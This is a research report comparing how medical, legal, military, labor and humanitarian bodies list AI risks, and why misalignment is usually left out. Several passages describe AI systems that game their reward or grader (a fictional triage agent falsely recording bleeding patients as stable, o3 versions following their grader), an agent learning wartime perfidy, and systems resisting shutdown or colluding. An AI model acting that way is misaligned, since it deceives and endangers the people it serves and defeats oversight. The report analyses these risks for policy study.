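The main AI developers' safety frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. They rarely include four harms that labor bodies list.

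- **Retaliation.** The AFL-CIO fears software that alerts managers when someone says the word "union". The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), whose members also include nurses and public employees, wants to protect workers who refuse to use AI systems that their employer introduced without consulting them.
- **Speed-up.** This is pressure to work faster for the same pay. The AFL-CIO connects it with injuries, stress and burnout.
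- **Deskilling.** The World Medical Association's concern here is for patients, whereas unions worry that a less skilled worker is cheaper and easier to replace. At the AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention, Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, accused billionaires of having "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us", as Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports.
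- **Wage share.** This is the part of the economy's income that goes to workers rather than owners. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quotes Shawn Fain, president of the car workers' union, demanding labor's "fair share" of the profits.

Developers have an understandable reason for leaving these risks out. They can test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but they can't test whether an employer will use it to punish a union organiser, because that depends on the workplace. The same monitoring software could help one employer prevent accidents and another speed up the work. Developers also have a commercial reason, because the employers who might misuse the software are their customers.

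Unions have conflicting interests. Hsu and Martin (2026) report in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that construction unions are already benefiting from the data centre boom. The AFL-CIO's principles do not mention energy, water or climate, although the ETUC and the AFT both devote sections to them. The AFL-CIO's members include construction unions, whose interests may explain the omission, but the principles give no reason for it.

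### Unions on AI that escapes control

Some union texts from 2026 discuss AI systems that escape human direction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March by a broad coalition, opposes AI designed so that it can copy itself, improve itself or resist shutdown. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, lists the AFT, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute among its supporters. The declaration is not binding. It is graded adjacent, but it is a borderline case. A system that resists shutdown is plainly acting against its operators, but the coalition attributes this to reckless design and does not describe an unintended aim.

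Four months later, on 18 July, the AFT adopted *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a long resolution on harms to democracy, the environment, workers, children and economic equality. The resolution is official union policy. It is graded absent because it describes no unexpected behaviour by an AI system, and it uses "AI safety" to mean standards for products in schools. The union had already endorsed the declaration, so unfamiliarity with the subject cannot explain the omission.

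The union's president, Randi Weingarten, soon went further in AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026). Her column said that warnings of "rogue AI agents" that could "dominate and even extinguish humanity" were no longer science fiction, as VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* reports. An agent that tries to dominate humanity is pursuing an aim its makers did not intend, so the column is graded named. It appeared on 20 September, six days after *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) described a spate of reports about AI's destructive power. According to Share My Lesson's *AI Safety First*, the column opened by mentioning a "recent flurry of warnings", which suggests that the news prompted it.

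On 1 December, Weingarten called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks until enforceable, independently verified safeguards exist (*We Must Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). She also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without people. These demands are much stronger than anything in the AFL-CIO's principles, but the statement is graded only "adjacent". Weingarten describes autonomous systems "escaping meaningful human oversight" and attributes the danger to commercial competition and weak government, but she does not discuss what the systems might be trying to do.

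Her argument is still similar to a union's. She objects to companies deciding how much risk everyone else must accept, much as a union objects to an employer deciding alone how fast a production line runs. She also wants AI developers to make binding, independently checked commitments, like those the AFT already asks of companies that sell AI to schools. The column and the December statement give Weingarten's own position, while the July resolution is the union's adopted policy.

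## Humanitarian bodies: harm to people in war and in aid programmes

People who live near a front line cannot bargain over military AI the way workers can bargain with an employer over its software, and people who depend on food aid can refuse an agency's software only if they can manage without the food. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states under the Geneva Conventions to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict, deals with both groups. Its paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, first published in 2019, treats AI in warfare and AI in relief work as "distinct" subjects, and humanitarian bodies still keep a separate list of risks for each.

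### Starting from what a weapon does to people

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, gives the clearest list of AI risks in war. It responds to the UN General Assembly's request that the secretary-general collect views on military AI. The submission states the ICRC's official position and is not binding.

The ICRC calls its approach to weapons "effects-based". It examines how a weapon or way of fighting affects combatants and civilians, looking at the harm done by weapons that armed forces already use and the foreseeable effects of those they do not. It then raises concerns about weapons whose effects create legal or ethical problems or other risks of harm.

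Landmines are an example of the first kind. According to the ICRC's 2024 report on challenges to the law of war, mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 4,710 people in 2022, and about 85% of the recorded casualties were civilians. Blinding laser weapons are an example of the second, because states acted on their likely effects before armies had used them widely.

This method is more open to new risks than GC REAIM's rule about what systems could "potentially do", because the ICRC will act on a foreseeable harm even if nobody has seen it yet. But because the ICRC sorts harms by effect and not by cause, it classifies a strike on a bus full of civilians the same way whether a sensor failed or the weapon had learned the wrong goal. The submission gives no casualty figures for AI and relies mostly on legal analysis, expert consultations and earlier ICRC reports.

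### Three military uses

The ICRC singles out three uses of AI as posing "particularly significant risks": autonomous weapon systems, decision-support systems, and cyber and information operations. It does not rank them.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, strikes when its sensors detect something matching a general target profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. This definition includes landmines. The commander does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active.

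According to the 2024 report, a taxi that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a military target only while it is carrying them. A weapon launched to destroy it might reach it an hour later, when a family is inside. Although the weapon would have worked as designed, changes on the battlefield would have made the result unpredictable.

Machine learning also makes the weapon itself unpredictable. The ICRC compares using a weapon to "blind firing" if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. A weapon that keeps learning may change how it works after an attack begins and apply force in a way its user did not foresee.

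Swarms of coordinating machines may behave in ways that nobody can adequately predict from their design. The position paper argues that a commander could know a swarm's performance only as a set of probabilities, which is not enough to direct it or limit its effects. It concludes that learning weapons of this kind would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal under the law of war. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the ICRC also wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, but not all autonomous weapons.

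Artillery shells also land according to probabilities, and the ICRC asks only for a "reasonable degree of certainty". But the spread of shells depends mostly on physics, which the enemy cannot change. The probabilities for a swarm hold only for the conditions its designers anticipated, and an enemy will try hard to create other conditions.

The worry that a weapon may change after launch overlaps only partly with misalignment. Engineers could prevent such change by turning off the weapon's learning before launch, but a weapon that had already learned the wrong goal would keep it.

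**Decision-support systems** often influence human decisions significantly, according to the ICRC's 2024 report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. The report describes how several might work in a chain. One classifies possible targets in drone footage, a second recommends a weapon, and a third forecasts how the enemy will respond. If the first mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, the other two build on the mistake. The commander then sees three outputs that agree but all depend on the same error. The ICRC calls this a cascading error.

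Such errors are harder to catch for several reasons. Enemies change tactics to surprise each other, so training data can go out of date soon after a war starts. Automation bias is stronger under stress, and the ICRC fears that a commander will end up as a "human rubber stamp".

It also suggests that these systems could help armies find out where civilians are or recognise protected emblems. Its annex recommends 16 precautions for armed forces, including first asking whether a task needs such a tool, checking the tool's output against other intelligence, and sometimes deliberately slowing down to leave time for thought.

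In its submission, the ICRC comes close to explaining how misalignment arises when it notes that AI works better with clear, well-defined goals. In the 2024 report it adds that the judgements the law requires, such as whether harm to civilians would be excessive, are unlikely to produce such goals. An AI safety researcher would add that a developer may then settle for an approximate goal, which is one of the routes to misalignment that Bengio and colleagues describe. The ICRC concludes instead that AI is unsuited to these judgements. That is a sound reason not to build such a system, but it is less useful to anyone who has to inspect one that an army has built anyway.

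**Cyber and information operations.** The ICRC is concerned that AI tools will find weaknesses in software and carry out attacks by themselves, damaging civilian infrastructure or escalating a conflict. It is also concerned about fabricated text, images and video that encourage violence or disrupt relief work. It does not discuss agents that attack a network without being told to, although the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was roughly that kind of attack.

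### Only people can obey the law

All three parts of the list rest on the premise that the people using an AI system must comply with the law and the system itself cannot. The ICRC's position paper argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities that act only through people, so the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must fulfil the duties in the law of war. The 2024 report adds the ethical point that people have moral agency and "inanimate objects", including software, do not.

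The ICRC argues that the person who launches an autonomous weapon has made the decision to strike, though supporters of these weapons sometimes say the machine decides whom to strike. It therefore considers it fair to compare a commander who uses an autonomous weapon with one who uses an ordinary weapon, but not a soldier's judgement with a machine's.

Under this premise, a weapon with aims of its own is just another weapon whose effects the user cannot foresee. One advantage is that a lawyer reviewing the weapon does not have to establish what it was trying to do, so Großmann's objection that nobody can infer misalignment from a bad outcome is not a problem. Another is that the commander cannot blame the machine.

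Predictability is a poor substitute for knowing a system's goals, because a misaligned weapon could behave consistently throughout a legal review and differently in combat. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, whether the late version kept its promise depended largely on what it had read about its grader.

The premise also leaves open whether software can have aims, which is a separate question from whether it has moral agency. A dog has no moral agency, and its owner is responsible for its bites, but the owner still needs to know whether the dog is inclined to bite.

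The ICRC's latest statements describe the risk in the same way. On 12 November 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a statement by its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, urging states to ensure that the future of warfare is not "handed over to machines", a phrase that describes people giving control away. Twelve days later, in *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), she told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control, which is loss of control in the military sense.

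The submission's grade is adjacent because it describes emergent behaviour and force that the user did not foresee, but attributes them to opacity, machine learning and the interaction of many machines. The position paper gets the same grade for the same reason. The submission also asks armed forces to check after each use whether a decision-support system "functioned as intended", and to suspend it if there are problems. These checks could expose a misaligned system if the reviewers thought to look for signs that it had an aim of its own.

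Two outside researchers, Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, have described the case that the ICRC leaves out. According to the Asser Institute's *[New blogpost] Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), an AI agent defending a military network could discover that attacks stop when it disguises itself as a Red Cross website, because the attackers break off in good faith to avoid hitting a humanitarian target. The agent's operators never wanted this, and it might happen too quickly for them to notice.

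The grade is "named" because the agent learns to meet its target in a way its operators did not intend. The case is theoretical, and the two researchers speak only for themselves.

It is also a difficult case for the ICRC's premise. Under the law of war, perfidy means winning an enemy's trust in a legal protection with the intent to betray that trust. No person here had that intent, so a prosecutor would have to look for fault elsewhere, perhaps in how the operators supervised the agent.

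### AI inside relief agencies

Aid workers have taken up AI faster than their employers have written rules for it. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, which support the sector, ran an online survey in May and June 2025 that drew 2,539 responses. Their report, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025* (2025), found that 70% of respondents used AI daily or weekly, 69% used commercial products such as ChatGPT, and 64% had received little or no AI training. Fewer than a quarter had a formal AI policy at work.

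*How are humanitarians using AI in 2025* (2025), the full report by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, covers 144 countries and territories and uses the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff use without their organisation's approval. The two organisations' follow-up *Briefing note* (January 2026) is based on 1,729 responses and found that individual staff, using commercial products, still drove most of the uptake.

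People who are interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, so these figures probably overstate how much aid workers use it. That bias is a weaker explanation for the lack of policies, since people who use AI every day ought to know their employer's rules. The surveys covered only aid workers, so they don't show what aid recipients think of AI. *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* gives a plausible reason for the rapid adoption when it calls AI the "technology of humanitarian austerity". Needs are growing while budgets shrink, and software appears to offer a way to close the gap.

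The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024. Its senior policy adviser Pierrick Devidal described the thinking behind it in *Trying to square the circle* (2024). The ICRC decided to start from a humanitarian problem and then ask whether AI could help solve it safely. It treats office software as lower risk than software that affects the delivery of aid or contact with the people who receive it. On openness, Devidal argues that an organisation that cannot explain when, why and how it uses AI should probably not use it.

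In June 2026 the ICRC, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) and eight national societies prepared a draft resolution on digital technology, *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies in humanitarian action* (ICRC and IFRC, 2026). The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Documents* for its 2026 Council of Delegates list the resolution as a draft. The draft and Devidal's account together give a fairly full list of the risks in relief work.

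| Risk | Harm in view | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Data on vulnerable people | Loss, mishandling, surveillance, or access by outsiders | Protection that matches the sensitivity of the data; plans for breaches |
| Exclusion | People without digital access, or whom biased software serves badly, miss out on aid | Consultation, and a choice between digital and non-digital methods |
| Dependence on vendors | Switching becomes too expensive, or the vendor's politics damage trust in the agency | Several suppliers, open-source software, checks on companies |
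| Lack of consent | People have to deal with AI to get help | An accessible alternative for those who cannot or do not want to use AI |
| Weak accountability | Nobody explains a decision or corrects it | Disclosure, complaints and remedies |
| Environment | Digital supply chains add to pollution and climate change | Attention to the whole life cycle of equipment |

The draft resolution counts lawful access by outsiders as a risk alongside unlawful access. This makes sense in relief work, because a valid request for data from the government a refugee fled could be as dangerous to the refugee as a hack.

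Dependence on vendors is a larger worry in humanitarian work than in medicine or law. A relief agency needs every side in a war to believe it is neutral. If it buys software from a company that also supplies one of the armies, the other side may stop letting the agency's staff through. The draft also states that the remedies conflict, since an agency that wants fewer systems and better security may come to rely more on a few large providers.

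Consent is the weakest entry. The draft calls for agencies to consult affected people but never mentions their consent. Devidal comes closer by asking for alternatives for people who do not want to rely on AI. But people can refuse AI only if the alternative works about as well. Most hungry people will choose a chatbot they can reach in a minute over a person they must wait a day to see.

An earlier outline, the ICRC and IFRC's *Humanitarian accountability of technology* (2025), dealt with AI more directly. It warned that "nondeterministic tools such as generative AI", which can give different answers to the same question, may hide biases, and it listed human control in high-risk settings among the main challenges. The June draft makes neither point in those terms. This may not reflect a change of view, because the outline included explanatory notes that a resolution would normally leave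 out.

The outline is graded adjacent because it describes variable behaviour and attributes it to the type of tool. The June draft is graded absent because it says that the risks of new technologies are less predictable but does not describe any system behaving unexpectedly.

Devidal's article is also graded absent, although he uses the word "misalignment", by which he means that AI systems may conflict with existing laws and ethical standards. He denies that technologies are "just tools", but he traces their values to politics and to the people who make them. In his view, humans, not AI, will save or destroy the world. This is close to the ICRC's premise about weapons, and it leaves equally little room for a system whose aims came from neither its makers nor its users.

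Written policies are also incomplete evidence of what agencies do. An LSE (2026) consultancy paper, based on documents and a small, unrepresentative set of interviews, notes that AI policies tend to leave out internal operational detail.

### Foresight in war, refusal in aid

For weapons, the ICRC asks whether the user can foresee and limit the effects. For aid, the main question is whether the people affected can refuse the system, question it or get a mistake corrected. The questions differ because a civilian cannot decline an air strike, so the commander has to check the likely effects before launch, while someone wrongly turned away by a food programme can still complain afterwards.

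Harm is hard to foresee when a system behaves well in tests, and people who do not know that software has harmed them are unlikely to complain. For example, if an agency rewards its planning software for the number of deliveries completed, the software might learn to skip remote villages, where deliveries often fail. Villagers who were never told about the programme would have no reason to complain.

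The two lists share the concern that machines will replace direct contact between people. The submission asks armies that use AI in detention to keep meeting their detainees, partly to spot problems early. The ICRC's page on its human-centred approach says ICRC staff should stay close to the people they help because closeness builds trust.

*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, gives the personal view of Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit and humanitarian practitioner. He objects both to weapons that target people and to databases that register refugees, because either may treat a person as a unit to process. He also asks whose values people mean when they speak of aligning AI with human values. That question is about which aim to choose, but a system could still fail to adopt the chosen aim.

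The two lists conflict on data. The submission calls for developers to use data on where civilians are and how they move, so that armies can avoid harming them. Relief agencies are likely to hold some of this information, and the draft resolution treats outside access to it as a danger. An agency that shared its records with an army might prevent a strike on a crowded shelter, but the same records could help the army find people to detain.

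Shared computer systems also link harm in war to harm in aid programmes. The 2024 report warns that a commercial data centre can lose its legal protection from attack if armed forces use it, and that civilians who depend on it may then suffer. If a relief agency rents space in the same data centre as an army, a lawful attack on the army's files could also destroy the agency's lists of the people it feeds.

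## What the five lists leave out in common

Suppose an army and a relief agency run a field hospital together, and an AI agent decides the order in which patients see a surgeon. Its developers rewarded it in training for keeping queues short. Patients it records as stable leave the urgent queue, so it has learned to record patients as stable, including some whose data already show falling blood pressure. One of them bleeds to death while waiting.

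The case is fictional, but the agent behaved like the model Højmark and colleagues tested, which followed its grader rather than its developers. Its behaviour also meets Shah and colleagues' test for misalignment, because the agent had the readings showing that its entry was false.

### One death under five headings

The hospital's doctors would treat the death as a failure of patient safety. The World Medical Association warns that software can drift when it is used on new kinds of patients, so they would check whether their wounded differ from the people in the training data. An army investigator, following GC REAIM's advice, would first ask whether the staff used the system in line with doctrine. The investigator might not treat the case as urgent, since the commission ranks military medicine below weapons and intelligence. The relief agency would object that nobody told the patient that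 software had set his place in the queue or how he could challenge it, which the Red Cross and Red Crescent draft resolution counts as weak accountability.

A nurses' union would ask who set a target for queues, and whether a nurse who doubted the record could overrule it without retaliation. Lawyers would ask whom the family can sue. The answer might be nobody, because no person intended the false entry. The Law Commission of England and Wales calls this a liability gap.

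All five investigations could find something true, and some of the remedies would save lives. A nurse with the right to overrule the agent might have sent the patient to surgery. But none of the five headings covers what the agent had learned to pursue, a queue that looked short in the records. If a hospital added data on blast injuries and retrained its nurses, the agent would still have that aim and might start recording patients as transferred instead. A second hospital that used the same agent but saw no blast injuries could read the doctors' report and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

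### The five communities compared

Several of the bodies do not rank their risks, so the second column of this table lists the harms that appear most often or first in their documents.

| Community | Leading harm | Supposed cause | Grade of its bodies' documents | Who names misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Wrong or biased answers that hurt patients | Poor data, new kinds of patients, over-reliance | Mostly adjacent | Individual physicians and public health researchers |
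| Legal | False citations in court | A limited tool and a lawyer who did not check | Adjacent | Legal scholars |
| Military | Unintended attacks and escalation | Unreliable systems, haste, uncritical operators | Mostly adjacent | GC REAIM, in one short passage |
| Labor | Job loss, surveillance, weaker bargaining power | Employers' decisions | Adjacent or absent | The president of the American Federation of Teachers, in a column |
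| Humanitarian | In war, strikes with unforeseen effects; in aid, exclusion and exposed data | Unpredictable weapons; choices by agencies and vendors | Adjacent or absent | Two outside researchers |

Organisations, commissions and governments in the five communities issued 21 of the documents graded so far. Sixteen of these are graded adjacent, four absent, and only one, GC REAIM's report, named. The 21 are prominent examples and not a random sample, so another selection would give somewhat different proportions. Someone in every community has described misalignment, but outside the military they always did so in a personal capacity.

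### Four other possible gaps

The five lists all omit misalignment, and they may share other omissions. Four other risks to check for are problems that arise between AI agents, concentration of power, harm before deployment, and the moral status of AI systems. The lists cover more of these than their omission of misalignment might suggest.

The military and humanitarian documents discuss interacting systems at some length. GC REAIM makes the spread of faults between systems one of its four criteria, and the ICRC warns about swarms and cascading errors. The medical, legal and labor lists have no such entry and mostly describe one tool with one user or employer, a picture that will soon be too simple. If the field hospital's scheduling agent passes its records to a second agent that allocates blood, the second agent could send the blood elsewhere while working as intended. None of the five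 lists has a heading for collusion, in which agents coordinate against the people they work for.

All five bodies address concentration of power in some form. The World Health Organization and the European Trade Union Confederation both list the dominance of large companies, and the legal, military and humanitarian documents all discuss dependence on suppliers. These entries mostly concern companies' power over their customers. None of the lists has a separate heading for the danger that a small group could use AI to seize political power.

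The lists cover only some of the harms that occur before deployment. The European unions list the low pay of people who label training data, the AFL-CIO lists the use of creative work without consent, and several bodies mention energy, water or mining. The lists omit systems that are dangerous while their developers are still building them, such as the o3 versions that followed their grader during training. The professional bodies ask for checks before deployment, but these are meant to prevent harm afterwards. The clearest exception is Randi Weingarten's call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would happen largely inside a laboratory.

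None of the five lists covers the moral status of AI, meaning whether an AI system could have interests that matter for its own sake. The Law Commission's idea of legal personality comes closest, but its purpose is to give a claimant someone to sue. The ICRC's claim that software lacks moral agency concerns whether a machine can bear responsibility, which does not settle whether anyone could wrong it, since an infant bears no responsibility and can still suffer.

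### How complete the researchers' lists are

These omissions are less striking because AI researchers' own lists are also incomplete. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) checked those lists in *The AI Risk Repository*. They searched academic databases for documents that classify AI risks, asked their authors to suggest others, and followed citations to and from them. They extracted 1,612 risks from 65 such frameworks, with quotations and page numbers. They then revised the best-fitting existing taxonomy until it could cover the risks they had collected, which produced 24 subdomains.

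The average framework covers 8 of the 24 risk subdomains, or a third, and the fullest covers 19. The repository's first release, in August 2024, drew on 43 frameworks and had an average of 34%, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024). The frameworks added since then are therefore no more complete. Low coverage is not always a fault, since a list about privacy need not cover weapons.

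By a rough sorting, the World Medical Association's eight kinds of harm fall into about seven subdomains of the researchers' taxonomy, so its list is about as broad as a typical research framework. The taxonomy has no separate subdomain for the eighth harm, which concerns a patient's consent to care that involves AI. It does have a heading for misalignment, which the association's list lacks.

The subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals or values appears in 48% of the frameworks, compared with one professional document in 21. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Slattery and colleagues include systems that act against "ethical standards", so they may count some passages that we would grade only as adjacent. Even so, about half of the frameworks written specifically to classify AI risk do not mention misalignment.

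Researchers, like the professionals, focus mostly on risks that occur after deployment. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk by when it would occur according to its source. They placed 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before it, and the sources were unclear about the rest.

### What laws and companies mention

A related project tests whether governments fill these gaps. The MIT group and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used the 24 subdomains to map about 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how fully each document covers each risk on a three-point scale. According to CSET, the researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. Security weaknesses, unreliability, privacy and opacity received some of the fullest coverage. AI welfare,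 multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm received the least.

The collection consists mainly of American proposals in English, most of them federal, so it cannot show what the world's governments think. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to rate a document as covering a risk when the document only contains governance language. *AI Governance Map*, an earlier page from the initiative, warns that the model misapplied "governance failure" so badly that the category's high ranking meant nothing. The initiative says a systematic check of the ratings is still under way. But an error that inflates coverage cannot explain why some risks hardly appear.

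*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at 684 of the documents, all federal and last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These include bills that never became law, so the counts measure attention, not legal protection. Misalignment appears in 38 documents, and only ten of those describe specific measures against it.

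Companies give it even less space. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 539 annual reports and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model coded the passages that mention AI, and people reviewed every result. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk.

The table below sets the three sources side by side for nine of the 24 risks.

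| Risk | Research frameworks (65) | US federal documents (684) | Largest companies (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 13% | 41% |
| Unreliable performance | 56% | 38% | 18% |
| Weak security of AI systems | 37% | 49% | 15% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 32% | 12% | 6% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 5% | 3% |
| Misalignment | 48% | 6% | 2% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 3% | 0% |
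| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Comparing rows within a column is safer than comparing columns, because the three sets of documents serve different purposes. A research framework exists to list risks, while one of the federal documents deals with research fellowships in flood forecasting and wouldn't be expected to discuss misalignment. Within the federal column, documents mention unreliable performance almost seven times as often as misalignment, and the professional bodies show the same preference.

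The companies that build the technology do little better. Of the 100 largest companies, 13 develop general-purpose AI models. Eleven of these acknowledge discrimination, but only two acknowledge misalignment, which none of the other 87 companies mention. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. The study by Saeri and colleagues also can't show whether companies manage risks they don't write about.

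Annual filings in the United States show how a document's purpose shapes the risks it lists. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies for words related to AI. The share of companies that mention AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. A manual reading of 444 statements from 50 companies found mostly legal and competitive risks. Companies must by law list the main dangers to themselves and their securities. If the maker of the field hospital's agent filed such a report, the patient's death would most likely appear as a possible lawsuit.

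### What experts expect in each sector

How often a risk is mentioned is a poor guide to how serious it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged how serious AI risks are. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's anonymous ratings and reasons, so they can change their minds without deferring to a famous colleague.

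The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On average, they gave misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 9% if they take practical and affordable precautions.

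Those figures summarise expert beliefs and are probably too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves, all of them rated only subjects they work on, and specialists usually give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The experts also disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, an organisation responsible for public safety would normally want the risk on its list.

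The experts also rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 to 5. Health care received a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and over-reliance. These ratings independently support the medical associations' choice to prioritize all three, but they don't justify leaving out misalignment. The experts rated national security as extremely vulnerable to AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception. The military lists cover weapons and cyberattacks much better than deception by the system itself.

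The sectors fit the other communities less well. Law firms share a sector with accountants, engineers and marketing agencies, and relief work has no sector of its own. Workers appear in a separate rating of the people involved, as part of a group called "affected stakeholders" that includes employees subject to AI decisions. Experts rated this group highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk and gave it little responsibility for prevention. Unions take a similar view.

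Hung and colleagues compared the sector ratings with their federal documents. For each risk, they converted a sector's rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Finance has the top rating for fraud but appears in only 20% of the documents on fraud, so its gap is 0.8. Finance and health care had the largest combined gaps across all 24 risks, after adjusting for how much detail the documents give. The result may exaggerate the problem, because the collection leaves out general laws, which already regulate banks and hospitals closely.

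Participants in the Delphi study estimated about an 18% chance of catastrophe from concentration of power, and 11% even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument for why this might be hard to fix. Ordinary people have some power now because economies and states need their work and consent, but strikes and votes may count for less as AI replaces people. This matters especially to unions, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. The AFL-CIO's list of priorities puts bargaining first but omits the possibility that AI makes bargaining pointless.

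The study had a category for AI welfare but could not measure it properly. The scale of harm covered people, property, the environment and institutions, so the instructions told experts to adapt the human rights column for AI systems. Several replied that they did not know how. The researchers left the results out of their main figures and warned readers not to conclude from the low ratings that the subject is unimportant.

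### Deskilling, the gap on the other side

AI researchers and developers have blind spots as well, and deskilling is a serious one. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for it in the technical documentation for seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025, and in the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Developers wrote regularly about discrimination, harmful content, misuse and false information, but seldom about the effects of heavy use on people's thinking or mental health. Of roughly 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with such effects. Two papers were about addiction and none was about deskilling.

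A keyword search misses papers that discuss the loss of skills in other words, such as "over-reliance", or only in the main text, so the true number is probably above zero. It would have to be far higher to match the attention from professional bodies, since the medical, legal, military and labor documents all mention the problem. One reason Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest for the gap is that toxic text is easy to spot in a single answer, while the loss of a skill shows up only over many conversations.

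The research frameworks do somewhat better on deskilling than the conference papers. Slattery and colleagues have no subdomain called deskilling, but their entry on the loss of human agency includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", and a third of the frameworks cover that entry. The entry also includes people handing important decisions to machines, so a framework can count as covering it without mentioning skills.

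In the field hospital, an investigator using an AI laboratory's list might discover within a day that the agent was optimizing for short queues, and recommend switching it off. An investigator using the doctors' and unions' lists would also ask whether nurses who had followed the agent's order for a year could still tell at a glance which patient needed the surgeon first.

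## Why misalignment drops out

Guidelines rarely record which risks their drafters considered and rejected, so readers have to infer the reasons for an omission from what professional bodies include elsewhere and from the few texts that do mention misalignment. Six explanations are worth testing. Drafters may consider only risks to the people their body protects, list only recorded harms, know AI only as a finished product, insist that a person be responsible for every outcome, describe only problems their members can address, or use earlier texts as the starting point for negotiating new ones.

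### Mandate

A body with a mandate protects a defined group, such as patients or union members. If this explains why these bodies leave out misalignment, we would expect associations to ignore it when it threatens humanity in general and mention it when it threatens the group they protect. The first half of that prediction holds, since none of the medical associations' documents repeats Federspiel and colleagues' 2023 call for a moratorium on self-improving AI.

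Discharge software that recorded patients as recovered in order to meet a target would harm them directly. That harm is well within the World Medical Association's remit, but the association's statement does not describe such a case, so its remit does not explain the omission.

Organizations can also interpret their mandates broadly. The doctors who campaigned against nuclear war treated it as a medical matter, and Federspiel and colleagues treated AI the same way. The World Medical Association's outgoing president said the association decides subject by subject what falls within its mandate. A mandate gives drafters an acceptable reason to leave something out, but it seldom requires them to.

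### Evidence

Many lists include only harms that somebody has already counted. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of how people build and use classifications, gives the example of the International Classification of Diseases, the worldwide list of illnesses and causes of death. Its full title includes the word "statistical", which means that its editors enter only statistically significant diseases. A doctor may know of a rare disease that has no entry.

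Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star compared working classifications with an ideal one, which would follow consistent principles, put each thing in exactly one category and cover everything in its field. No system they had looked at met all three conditions. They noticed that record keepers may know about an anomaly and leave it out because adding it would take too much money or political effort. They also argued that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They thought this was unavoidable, but also an ethical choice that drafters should recognise as one.

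ECRI's annual ranking of health hazards works much like the disease classification, and the legal profession's attention to invented citations also follows recorded cases. If this explanation is right, misalignment will join a list once enough people have reported cases of it. But hospital staff can report a case as misalignment only if they know the category. Otherwise they will choose the nearest heading, and no cases of misalignment will be counted.

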